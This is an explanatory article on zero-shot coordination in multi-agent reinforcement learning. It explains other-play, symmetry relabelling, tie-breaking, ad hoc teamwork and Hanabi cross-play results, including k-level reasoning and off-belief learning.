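# Zero-shot coordination and other-play: cooperating with partners never met before

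## What is the zero-shot coordination problem, and how does it differ from ad hoc teamwork?

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The aim is to build agents that cooperate well with a partner at their first meeting, without having trained together or had a chance to agree on a plan. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. An older field, ad hoc teamwork, also studies cooperation with strangers, but under different assumptions about who the strangers are.

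The standard illustration is a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, once, without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive that lever's reward; otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The levers have no numbers or colours, so the players can tell them apart only by their rewards.

A programmer could train agents for this game by self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it trained with. Training settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers at random, and the pair then scores 1.0, the maximum, every time. A second programmer who runs the same training independently also gets a perfect pair, but probably on a different lever. When an agent from the first pair plays with one from the second, they choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so their average score is about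 0.11.

The agents would have done far better with the 0.9 lever. Two agents that both pull it earn 0.9, and they can settle on it independently because it is the only lever with that reward. But self-play will not choose it, because each training run can reach 1.0 with another lever. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training and then failed to coordinate with separately trained agents.

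Cross-play means testing agents together after training them separately. The score falls from 1.0 in self-play to 0.11 in cross-play because separate training runs can settle on different conventions, which are shared habits that work only because both partners follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of Americans driving on the right. Driving on the left would work just as well. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) detects conventions by pairing every agent in a collection with every other and recording the scores in a grid called the cross-play matrix. Agents share a convention if they do well with the same partners and badly with the same partners. For nine self-play agents, one on each 1.0 lever, the grid would have 1.0 down the diagonal and zero everywhere else.

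Before researchers worried about zero-shot coordination, self-play had done very well in the competitive games of chess, Go and poker. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that all optimal policies are interchangeable in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent with an optimal policy therefore does just as well against an optimal opponent it has never met. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. The paper gives the example of two robots on a collision course, each able to swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Self-play teaches each robot to swerve to one side, and robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Slowing down corresponds to the 0.9 lever.

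### The question for designers

Most cooperative tasks take more than one step, and the agents see different things. The standard model for these tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of a set of world states, a list of actions for each agent, the probability that a given combination of actions moves the world from one state to another, a rule for what each agent observes, and a single reward shared by all agents. The card game Hanabi, in which players see their partners' cards but not their own, fits this model and is the field's main test.

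A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for everything it may have seen so far. In the lever game the agents observe nothing, so a policy is just ten probabilities, one for each lever. J(π, ρ) is the average total reward when one agent follows policy π and the other follows ρ. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J. Cross-play pairs π from one such search with ρ from another. Neither search optimized J for that pair, so it can be low.

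Hu and colleagues therefore considered independent designers whose agents will have to work together in Dec-POMDPs that nobody can specify in advance, such as car makers whose vehicles meet in unfamiliar traffic. The designers cannot coordinate on policies, but they can agree on a learning rule, a general procedure that takes a description of a game and returns a policy for it. Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule they should choose. Self-play is one candidate, and it earns 0.11 on average in the lever game. Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which trains an agent with a partner whose policy the program relabels at random, and it picks the 0.9 lever.

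Treutlein and colleagues describe the test that follows from this. Each designer runs the agreed rule to get a policy for every seat in the game, then keeps the policy for one seat and discards the rest. The remaining policies play a single episode together, meaning one game from start to finish. Treutlein and colleagues interpret this set-up as a model of how people approach a coordination puzzle, each thinking alone but in roughly the same way.

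The most important restriction is that the designers know the game but have no shared names for its states, actions or observations. Without this restriction, they could agree on the rule "pull the lever that comes first in the list" and score 1.0. That rule is still an arbitrary convention, and it fails if two firms' software lists the levers in different orders.

"Zero-shot" means that the partners get no practice together, and an agent cannot retrain or study records of its partner beforehand. It can still respond to its partner's earlier moves, because its policy takes in the whole history of the game. Treutlein and colleagues note that in many settings the best zero-shot policies set up a convention during the episode.

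### The older problem of ad hoc teamwork

Researchers had by then spent years studying how agents can work with unfamiliar teammates. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of cooperation between language models, traces this field, called ad hoc teamwork, to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, and the field's formal definition to *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010) by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues.

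That paper opens with an example set in a park in a foreign country, where a cyclist falls and is badly hurt and the few people nearby run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance, while others check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor. The helpers all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or who has learned first aid, and they may not share a language. The other main example is a pick-up game of football. A good player who joins strangers quickly judges how strong they are, then takes the centre of the field among weaker players or a supporting role among better ones. She may also make a few precise passes early on to show the others how to use her.

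Stone and colleagues challenged their field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member is able to contribute. They also said how to tell whether one candidate is better at this than another:

1. Sample a task from the domain of interest, for instance a football match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team of at least two agents from a pool of possible teammates, making sure that this team can do the task to some minimum standard on average.
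3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, let the team perform the task, and add the score to that candidate's total. Do the same with the second candidate, on the same task and with the same teammates.
5. Repeat with new tasks and teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for that domain and that pool.

The original team could do the job, so a suitable agent could fill the empty place. The candidates know what the pool contains but not which of its members they will meet. If the pool is infinite, they may know only a few limits on its members, such as a top speed of two metres a second. The test's ranking of candidates holds only for the pool used, which the tester chooses.

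The teammates themselves cannot be improved. They may be old software that nobody can change any more, and the paper mentions the COBOL programmers who came out of retirement to deal with the Y2K bug. Stone and Kraus illustrate the constraint with a small theoretical example in which a teacher and a learner take turns at a slot machine with three arms. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average and may pull any of them. The learner cannot reach the best arm, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid better so far. The teacher can take the best arm every time, or give up some reward to show the learner what another arm pays. Because the learner cannot be reprogrammed, the mathematics concerns when a demonstration is worth the lost reward. The same group, with Noa Agmon, extended the idea in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (2013), where a better-informed agent tries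 to steer its teammate towards the best joint result.

### Learning during play, and who the partner is

Hu and colleagues name two differences between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. One is that an ad hoc agent typically learns about its teammates while it plays. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes a common method, in which the agent starts with a set of hypothetical teammate types, updates the probability of each type as it watches the others act, and chooses its actions accordingly.

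The lever game shows how much an agent can gain by observing its partner. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, the partner always pulls the same 1.0 lever, and the agent sees which lever that was after each round. If the agent guesses in the first round and then copies its partner, it scores about 9.1 out of 10 on average. In a one-round game it averages 0.11, because it has no later round in which to use what it learned. Copying also depends on the partner not changing levers. Two copiers that start on different levers swap every round and never match. Stone and colleagues warned that even simple games become intricate when the teammate adapts too.

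The other difference concerns the partner's design. Ad hoc teammates may be of any make, including agents that somebody trained by self-play with no thought of strangers. A zero-shot agent needs to do well only with partners whose designers were working on the same problem. This may look like a technicality, but it reverses the right answer in the lever game:

| Lever pulled | Average score with self-play partners | Score with a partner built to meet strangers |
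|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 1.0 levers | 1/9, about 0.11 | 0 |
| The 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.9 |

Self-play partners are spread over the nine 1.0 levers and never pull the 0.9 lever. Against them, the 0.9 lever earns nothing and any 1.0 lever earns 1/9 on average. Treutlein and colleagues therefore expect an ad hoc agent trained against such a population to pick among the 1.0 levers at random. This is the best reply available, but it earns little because the partners are bad at coordinating with anyone they did not train with. If both designers instead build their agents to play with strangers, both agents pull the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9, and neither would gain by switching.

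Real populations could be mixed. Suppose a fraction p of possible partners pull the 0.9 lever, and the rest come from self-play and are spread evenly across the nine 1.0 levers. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9p on average and each 1.0 lever earns (1 − p)/9, which are equal when p is about 11%. Above that threshold, the 0.9 lever is the better choice, even if most partners don't pull it. The threshold depends on the number of 1.0 levers, though. With only two, it rises to about 36%, and an agent built on the zero-shot assumption would more often choose the worse lever.

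Mirsky and colleagues instead class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. In ad hoc teamwork more generally, teammates may also have private goals that do not conflict with the common one. This is accurate about rewards, but it misses the difference shown by the lever example, where the best lever differs between the two columns of the table even though the rewards are the same. The zero-shot problem could still be fitted into the 2010 test by filling the pool with agents built to work with strangers. But what those agents do depends on the learning rule their designers chose, and the zero-shot problem is to find that rule. Zero-shot coordination therefore has to choose the agent and its partners together, whereas ad hoc teamwork looks for a good reply to a given pool.

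### Why not simply pick what stands out?

People often coordinate with strangers without any theory. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Any other place would work equally well if both people went there, but Grand Central stands out because of what New Yorkers and visitors know about the city. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites a series of experiments that support Schelling's idea, in which prominent labels were very effective at helping players coordinate when all the matching choices paid the same.

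If one of the 1.0 levers were red, two people would quite likely both pull it and get more than the 0.9 lever's payoff. Schelling's focal points depend on labels like this that mean something to both players, and Hu and colleagues deliberately design their setting so that agents share no such labels. The 0.9 lever also stands out, but because of its payoff, which is part of the game's description and would stay the same if the levers were renamed.

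This keeps the problem well defined but makes it somewhat less realistic. Sriraman and colleagues doubt that people reliably settle on the choice that can be identified however the options are named, even when one exists. They think people instead rely on conventions from their own background and past interactions, so they build agents that discover a partner's conventions and, if the partner is flexible, steer it to the best one it can follow.

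### Shared interests are not enough

Zero-shot coordination is part of cooperative AI, which studies how machines and people can improve their joint welfare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) arrange the field by how far the agents' interests agree. The range runs from games of pure common interest, where whatever is better for one agent is better for all, through a broad range of mixed motives to pure conflict. Zero-shot coordination belongs at the common-interest end. They found that machine learning leaned towards conflict, with 10 to 15 per cent of its citations to multi-agent work going to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

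Dafoe and colleagues observe that even agents with identical interests and an unlimited communication channel need some common ground before they can understand each other's messages. If one lever-puller could announce a choice, the other would have every reason to believe it and follow, but "the third from the left" helps only if both players see the levers from the same side.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, uses the term "miscoordination" for this kind of failure, in which agents have the same clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. The report demonstrates it with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. When an ambulance approaches from behind on a two-lane road, the American rules tell drivers to pull over to the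 right and the Indian rules to the left. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without the special training did so in 2 of 40. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions, the result is little evidence of how often such conflicts would arise on real roads. It does show that a pair can fail even when each model follows sensible rules.

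Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They think it will persist where communication is too slow or otherwise impractical, such as in split-second decisions, and they place zero-shot coordination among these cases.

The problem does not include conflicts of interest. Two athletes who each want the only medal have similar wishes but no common goal, and no convention would reconcile them. Hammond and colleagues treat such cases separately, partly because more capable agents could make them worse. Some everyday situations mix shared and conflicting interests. Two self-driving cars may each want to get ahead, but Hammond and colleagues count them as having nearly the same goal because a collision would harm both far more than overtaking would benefit either.

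## How does other-play choose a policy, and is it the best rule to agree on?

Other-play relabels a partner's policy at random, but only in ways that don't change how the game works, such as swapping two interchangeable levers. Hu and colleagues offered a proof that two designers could not agree on a better learning rule. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof and concluded that the problem itself needed restating.

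### Relabelling a game

A symmetry, written φ, renames the states, actions and observations of a game in such a way that the renamed game behaves exactly like the original. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take the actions a. A symmetry must satisfy

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

for every s, s′ and a, and matching equations must hold for the rewards and the observations. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, add that corresponding states must be equally likely as starting points.

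In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry. There are 9! = 362,880 of these, including the one that leaves every lever in place. Swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever is not a symmetry, because it changes what a matching pair earns. Hu and colleagues also describe a robot in a room with its goal at the centre. Flipping the room upside down is a symmetry as long as the actions "up" and "down" are swapped too.

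A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π always pulls lever 3, and φ exchanges levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) always pulls lever 7. In general, φ(π) takes the renamed action in the renamed situation with the same probability that π takes the original action in the original situation. A policy that stays the same under every symmetry is called symmetry-equivariant. "Always pull the 0.9 lever" is one such policy, and "pull one of the nine 1.0 levers at random" is another.

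The two training rules can now be put side by side. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

J(π₁, π₂),

the pair's average total reward. Other-play looks for the pair that maximises

the average, over all φ in Φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where Φ is the set of all the game's symmetries, each equally likely. The second agent still follows π₂, but under names that the first agent cannot predict.

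Suppose both policies always pull lever 3, which is worth 1.0. A random symmetry moves the partner's choice to any of the nine 1.0 levers with equal probability, so the other-play value is 1/9, the same as the cross-play score of self-play agents. If both policies pull the odd lever, worth 0.9, every symmetry leaves that choice unchanged and the value is 0.9. Mixing doesn't help, because if each agent pulls the odd lever with probability q, and that lever is worth v, the value is q²v + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at either q = 0 or q = 1. Other-play therefore picks the odd lever whenever it is worth more than 1/9. For example, it would choose a lever worth 0.12 over nine levers worth 1.0. That choice would look perverse to two people standing in front of the same row of levers, and it is right only if they have no other way to tell the levers apart.

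Forkel and colleagues use a smaller game in which a mismatch carries a penalty. Each player picks one of three actions. The pair earns 2 if both pick the first or both pick the second, and −2 if one picks the first and the other picks the second. If either player picks the third action, the pair earns 1. The only symmetry, apart from changing nothing, swaps the first two actions. "Always pick the first" has a self-play value of 2 but an other-play value of 0, the average of 2 and −2. "Always pick the third" has a value of 1 by either measure, so other-play chooses it.

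If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, no lever would stand out and the best possible average would be 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-play can stop an agent from always picking green, but it gives no guidance about which card to pick instead. The paper's remedy is to let each agent see where its partner is looking, which adds information the original game lacked.

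### Training in two sets of names

Hu and colleagues optimise this objective with a small change to ordinary self-play. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately, so both agents play the same game but with different names for its parts. The program translates everything an agent observes into that agent's names, and translates the agent's chosen action back before carrying it out.

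In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues relabel the five card colours using all 120 permutations, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. Suppose the agents start using a red hint to mean "play your newest card". The partner now sees the hint as some other colour in most episodes, so the habit doesn't help. Hints still work if they convey only their literal information, such as which cards have the same colour. The rest of the training is unchanged, so a programmer can add other-play to almost any self-play method.

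### The argument that no rule does better

Hu and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that relabelling both agents with the same symmetry changes nothing:

J(π₁, π₂) = J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)).

Two players who meet at lever 3 become two players who meet at lever 7, for the same reward. The proof also uses the fact that applying a fixed symmetry and then a random one amounts to applying a random one, much as shuffling a deck gives a random order whatever order it was in before. Put together, these facts mean that relabelling only the partner at random gives the same average score as relabelling both agents independently:

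average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = average over φ₁ and φ₂ of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)).

The right-hand side describes two designers who share no names for the levers. Each trains a policy under private names, which correspond to the real levers in a random way when the agents meet. Other-play therefore maximises in training the same score that the designers will get at the meeting. The random matching would scramble any other rule's output too, so Hu and colleagues concluded that no other rule could score higher. They also concluded that if one designer uses other-play, the other gains nothing by using a different rule. They called this the best possible "meta-equilibrium", meaning an equilibrium between learning rules instead of between moves in the game.

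But π₁ and π₂ in this calculation are two halves of the same trained pair. This is harmless if other-play has only one best solution, because both designers will then find it. If it has two, one designer may end up with π and the other with a different solution ρ. Their agents' score is then the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(ρ₂)), which does not appear in the proof. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy is unique, and then found a game where it is not.

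### Two best policies that clash

They first formalized the problem as the label-free coordination game. Its players are designers, who each choose a learning rule. Each designer runs the rule on a separate copy of the same game, in which random numbers replace the names of the states, actions and observations. The resulting policies are translated back into the original names for cross-play, and every designer receives the average score. The label-free coordination problem is to find the rule that earns the highest score when every designer adopts it.

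Treutlein and colleagues also widened the definition of a symmetry to include exchanging the players when their roles are interchangeable. Under this definition, the best policy can require randomness. Consider a one-round game that pays 1 if the players choose different actions, −1/2 if both choose the first and −1 if both choose the second. If each player is independently assigned one of the two roles at random, a pair of fixed choices averages at most 1/8, whereas choosing the first action with probability 4/7 in both roles averages 1/7. An ordinary Dec-POMDP always has a best policy without randomness, so this version of other-play, unlike Hu and colleagues' version, is not equivalent to self-play in a modified Dec-POMDP.

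The counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn +1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so each player tosses a coin, and they match half the time. After a match, their shared history lets "pull the same lever again" and "pull the other lever" each pick out one lever without naming it. Random relabelling doesn't change what either instruction means, because each symmetry renames the levers for the whole episode. After a mismatch, the players are interchangeable, so each must repeat its own choice with the same probability p. They then match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so the best they can average in the second round is 0.

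This leaves two policies, "repeat after a match" and "switch after a match", both of which toss coins after a mismatch:

| Pair | Total if the first round matches | Average total if it doesn't | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with repeat | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch with switch | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.5 |
| Repeat with switch | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −0.5 |

"Repeat" and "switch" both have an other-play value of 0.5, the highest of any policy, so a designer who runs other-play may get either. If each turns up half the time, two designers average 0, the same as if they tossed coins in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues ran the training 320 times. About 51% of the runs produced one policy and 49% the other, and agents from separate runs averaged −0.03.

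The example depends on there being exactly two levers. With ten, "switch" could mean any of nine levers, so "repeat" is the only best policy, which Treutlein and colleagues consider a good answer. Ties also arise in more complex games. Hu and colleagues found a Hanabi agent, trained with other-play, that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours cannot remove this convention, because it treats all colours alike, and another training run could equally well settle on a different card. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why Hanabi agents trained with other-play still did worse with strangers than with their training partners.

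### A shared tie-break

According to Treutlein and colleagues, designers can't avoid the tie by agreeing on a random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in a training run. Each designer's copy of the game has different names, so the training data differ, which is likely to have the same effect as changing the seed.

One proposed fix for other-play is to add tie-breaking. The designers agree on a function that assigns a number to every policy. Two policies must get the same number if they differ only in their names, and different numbers otherwise. Each designer then runs other-play several times and keeps the policy with the highest number.

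To build such a function, Treutlein and colleagues generate a small neural network with random weights from an agreed seed, and never train it. They run a policy for 2,048 episodes and, in each episode's record, replace the lever names with numbers in order of first appearance, starting from 0. Two matches on the same lever become 0, 0, 0, 0, and a match followed by both players switching to the same new lever becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, whatever the designer called the levers. The network maps each record to a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers.

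They proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination problem. Designers who all use it obtain the full other-play value, here 0.5, and none can gain by switching to another rule while the others keep it. In the experiment, the average score between policies from separate runs rose from −0.03 with no tie-break to 0.14 when each designer chose between two trained policies, 0.48 with four and 0.50 with eight or more. Two are too few because about a quarter of designers will have trained two policies of the unwanted kind.

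Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless rejected their own solution as an answer to zero-shot coordination. Nothing about a random network favors "repeat" over "switch", and only 4 of the 20 networks they tried favored "repeat", which they regard as the sensible choice. Designers who share such a network have agreed on an arbitrary convention hidden in their code. The ban on shared names was supposed to prevent such conventions, yet the best solution to the formal problem depends on one. They accept that a tie-break could be useful where a central authority can recommend one to everybody, and mention that a common preference for simplicity could justify "repeat".

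In another of their games, no tie-break gives a sensible result. The first two rounds resemble the two-lever game, but one player has an extra task in a third round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. They can therefore agree that after a mismatch a particular player will switch and the other will repeat, which guarantees a match in the second round. Policies that do this average 2 with their training partners. But which player switches is arbitrary, and so is the choice between both repeating and both switching after a match. That makes four incompatible best policies, and agents from separate other-play runs averaged only 0.90 together. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to repeat after a match and toss coins after a mismatch, which would average 1.5. Other-play never learns this policy because it scores below 2, so no tie-break among the best policies can select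 it.

A different definition of symmetry might help. In their 1988 general theory of how players select among equilibria, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used symmetries that can rename the levers separately in each round. This removes the tie between "repeat" and "switch" by ruling out both, but it also rules out useful coordination. In the ten-lever version of the two-round game, players who must choose at random in both rounds average −1.6, while players who may repeat a match average −0.7. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether an intermediate definition would remove the ties and keep the useful coordination.

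### Agreeing on ideas but not on code

They proposed a new statement of the problem instead. Designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code, so they can't share a random network. Each designer then writes a program independently and trains an agent on a randomly chosen game.

Treutlein and colleagues say that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and that they have no formal version of the new problem. "Repeat whatever worked" sounds like an idea and a table of random weights is clearly a detail, but "if in doubt, the player who moved first gives way" could be either. Without a formal version, nobody can prove that a rule is optimal for the new problem, as Treutlein and colleagues did for the old one. The restated problem is closer to what the field wanted, but it lacks the mathematics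 that exposed the flaw.

Researchers can still test how well a rule works when it is programmed in different ways. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the type of neural network, its starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained each version eight times on Yokai, a recent cooperative benchmark, and discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, and agents from separate runs of one version averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for other-play, but the result comes from one game. All the versions also came from one team and one base algorithm, so the test could not detect misunderstandings that arise when separate teams work from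 the same written description.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, follow the restated problem more literally. They propose that independent developers of language-model agents share only a short text of general principles, which each developer adds to the agent's instructions. One version is an instruction to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace. This expresses the idea behind other-play in plain language, without a list of symmetries or code. However, developers could still write an arbitrary convention into the text, so the line between ideas and details remains vague.

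### Somebody has to supply the symmetries

Other-play also has a practical limit, because the program can draw random symmetries only if it has a list of them or a way to generate them. Hu and colleagues assumed that the designer provides this. That is easy for levers or card colours. In traffic, or in any large simulated world, a designer may not know which exchanges leave the game unchanged, and other-play does not prevent conventions that depend on a symmetry the designer missed.

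A computer could search for the symmetries, but checking every possible renaming quickly becomes impractical. Ten levers have 3,628,800 orderings, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding a Dec-POMDP's symmetries is, in general, as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks of dots and lines are the same except for the names of the dots. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns approximate symmetries from play.

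## How well do other-play agents coordinate with one another, and have later methods done better?

Other-play agents coordinate perfectly in the lever game, where both always pull the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, a much harder test, other-play greatly raised the scores of separately trained agents but left a gap that later methods have almost closed. The best two-player score now comes from ordinary self-play with one setting changed, though both that method and the next-best one would fail in the lever game.

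### The game

In two-player Hanabi, as described in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. The players work together to build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. The player giving a hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. Discarding a card, or completing a stack with a 5, restores a token. Playing a card out of order loses the team one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0. Otherwise the score is the number of cards successfully played, up to 25, although some deals make 25 impossible.

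Because hints are scarce, players gain by giving them extra meaning. Self-play agents develop many conventions of this kind.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) note in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the 120 colour relabellings other-play uses are the game's only symmetries. The numbers are not interchangeable, because the 1s must be played first and there are more of them than of any other number.

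### The 2020 experiment

Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the strongest learning method for self-play in Hanabi at the time. They ran it with and without other-play, and with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained twelve agents for each of the four combinations, using four network designs with three random seeds each. Every pairing played 10,000 games.

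| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical and don't predict how well the agents will play with unfamiliar partners. Plain SAD agents badly misread each other's hints. For example, one used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

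Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, although it doesn't use symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. The two methods also worked well together, which suggests that arbitrary choices between colours were only part of the problem.

Cross-play scores also depended on network design. Other-play agents with the simplest networks scored almost perfectly with one another, but agents with larger networks developed a wider range of strategies and scored lower.

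### Conventions that relabelling leaves alone

The agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" was the worst partner in the other-play group. This fits Treutlein and colleagues' suggestion that the objective, not the training, causes the problem.

Later results support the suggestion too. When Hu and colleagues trained new other-play agents in 2021, the agents consistently used number hints to tell a partner which card to play. They averaged 22.81 with an agent that did the same, but only 4.05 with an equivalent agent that used colour hints because its early training had given extra reward for them. Relabelling the colours changes neither habit, so the other-play objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

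Other-play encourages equal treatment of the colours but does not guarantee it. Muglich and colleagues guaranteed it by averaging the network's output over a set of relabellings of the colours. With ten of the 120 relabellings, the cross-play score was 16.08, compared with 15.32 for the original other-play agents, a difference within the margin of error. The share of games in which the team lost all its lives fell from 31% to 20%, so stricter symmetry may make play safer, although it did not close the gap.

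### Reasoning in levels

Hu and colleagues also tried three alternatives to other-play in 2020. Two came from behavioural game theory, where researchers model people as reasoning a limited number of steps ahead. In k-level reasoning, level 0 plays at random and each higher level learns the best reply to the level just below it. In a cognitive hierarchy, each level learns to reply to a mixture of all the levels below. The best cross-play scores were 6.87 for k-level reasoning and 2.48 for cognitive hierarchies.

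The third alternative trained four agents together as a population. Agents from two such populations averaged about 20 with each other, but the networks in this test varied less than those in the main experiment. The two populations also used colour hints in incompatible ways, and did well together only because they seldom gave such hints.

K-level reasoning worked better when all its levels were trained at the same time. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) first trained five levels one after another and reached 17.17 in cross-play. Training all five at the same time raised the score to 22.14. Adding a final agent that learned to respond to the whole set of levels, with most weight on the top two, raised it to 23.29.

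The improvement came from training with a partner that kept changing. When levels are trained one at a time, level 5 practises with a finished level 4 and learns its quirks. It scored 22.77 with that partner but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, and lost all its lives in about 20% of games with them. When the levels train together, level 5 meets many versions of level 4, beginning with nearly random ones. Random moves carry little hidden meaning, so level 5 has to rely more on what the hints literally state. Trained this way, it scored 23.47 with familiar level-4 agents and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones.

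### Taking hints at face value

Off-belief learning prevents agents from reading private meanings into a partner's moves. It starts with a fixed base policy, π₀, and trains a new policy, π₁, on the assumption that all past moves came from π₀ and all future moves will come from π₁. If π₀ is random, the agent learns from a partner's hint only that a card is green, not why the partner chose to mention it.

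The main difference from k-level reasoning is the separation of past from future. Hu and colleagues use a small game to show why this matters. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1.

Self-play agents use the light to signal which animal is present, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others, so agents from different runs score either 10 or −10 together. A level-1 agent in a cognitive hierarchy ends the game because it expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal. An off-belief agent ignores the light and removes the barrier because it expects Bob to guess correctly once he can see the animal, which gives a total score of 5.

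The chosen policy follows the rule

π₁(a | τ) ∝ exp(Q(τ, a)/T),

where τ is what the agent has seen so far, Q(τ, a) is the average reward it expects from action a under the two assumptions, and T sets how often it picks weaker actions. Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ and T lead to exactly one π₁. At the last move, beliefs about the past depend only on π₀, so the rule fixes the choice. The move before depends on that choice, and so on back to the start. Two designers who agree on π₀ and T should therefore arrive at the same policy.

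For Hanabi, the program trains a network to predict a player's hidden cards from the history, assuming π₀ produced that history. It then samples a possible hand and simulates the next moves. With a random π₀, the resulting agents averaged 20.85 out of 25 points in cross-play and 20.92 in self-play, so nearly 21 points are available without any conventions.

Designers can repeat the process with π₁ as the new base policy. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible, so it can infer, for instance, that a partner who avoids an apparently good move knows a reason not to make it. Moves then gain extra meaning in a fixed order instead of by accident. Cross-play scores rose to 23.24 at level 2 and 23.76 at level 4, compared with 21.77 for other-play on the same network design.

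The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting a simultaneous move into two turns and hiding the first from the second player. This does not help in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, so each 1.0 lever seems to be worth 0.1 and the 0.9 lever 0.09. The second player therefore favours the 1.0 levers, and the first player responds by favouring them too. Because nothing distinguishes the nine 1.0 levers from one another, the players match about one time in nine when T is small and average 0.11, and repeating the process does not change this.

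### Learning the symmetries

*Expected Return Symmetries* keeps the other-play objective but replaces the list of symmetries with a broader class of relabellings, which need only turn the best self-play policies into equally good ones. Suppose matching on one action earns a point immediately, and matching on another earns it a step later. Swapping the actions changes how the game unfolds, so it is not a true symmetry, but the total score is the same.

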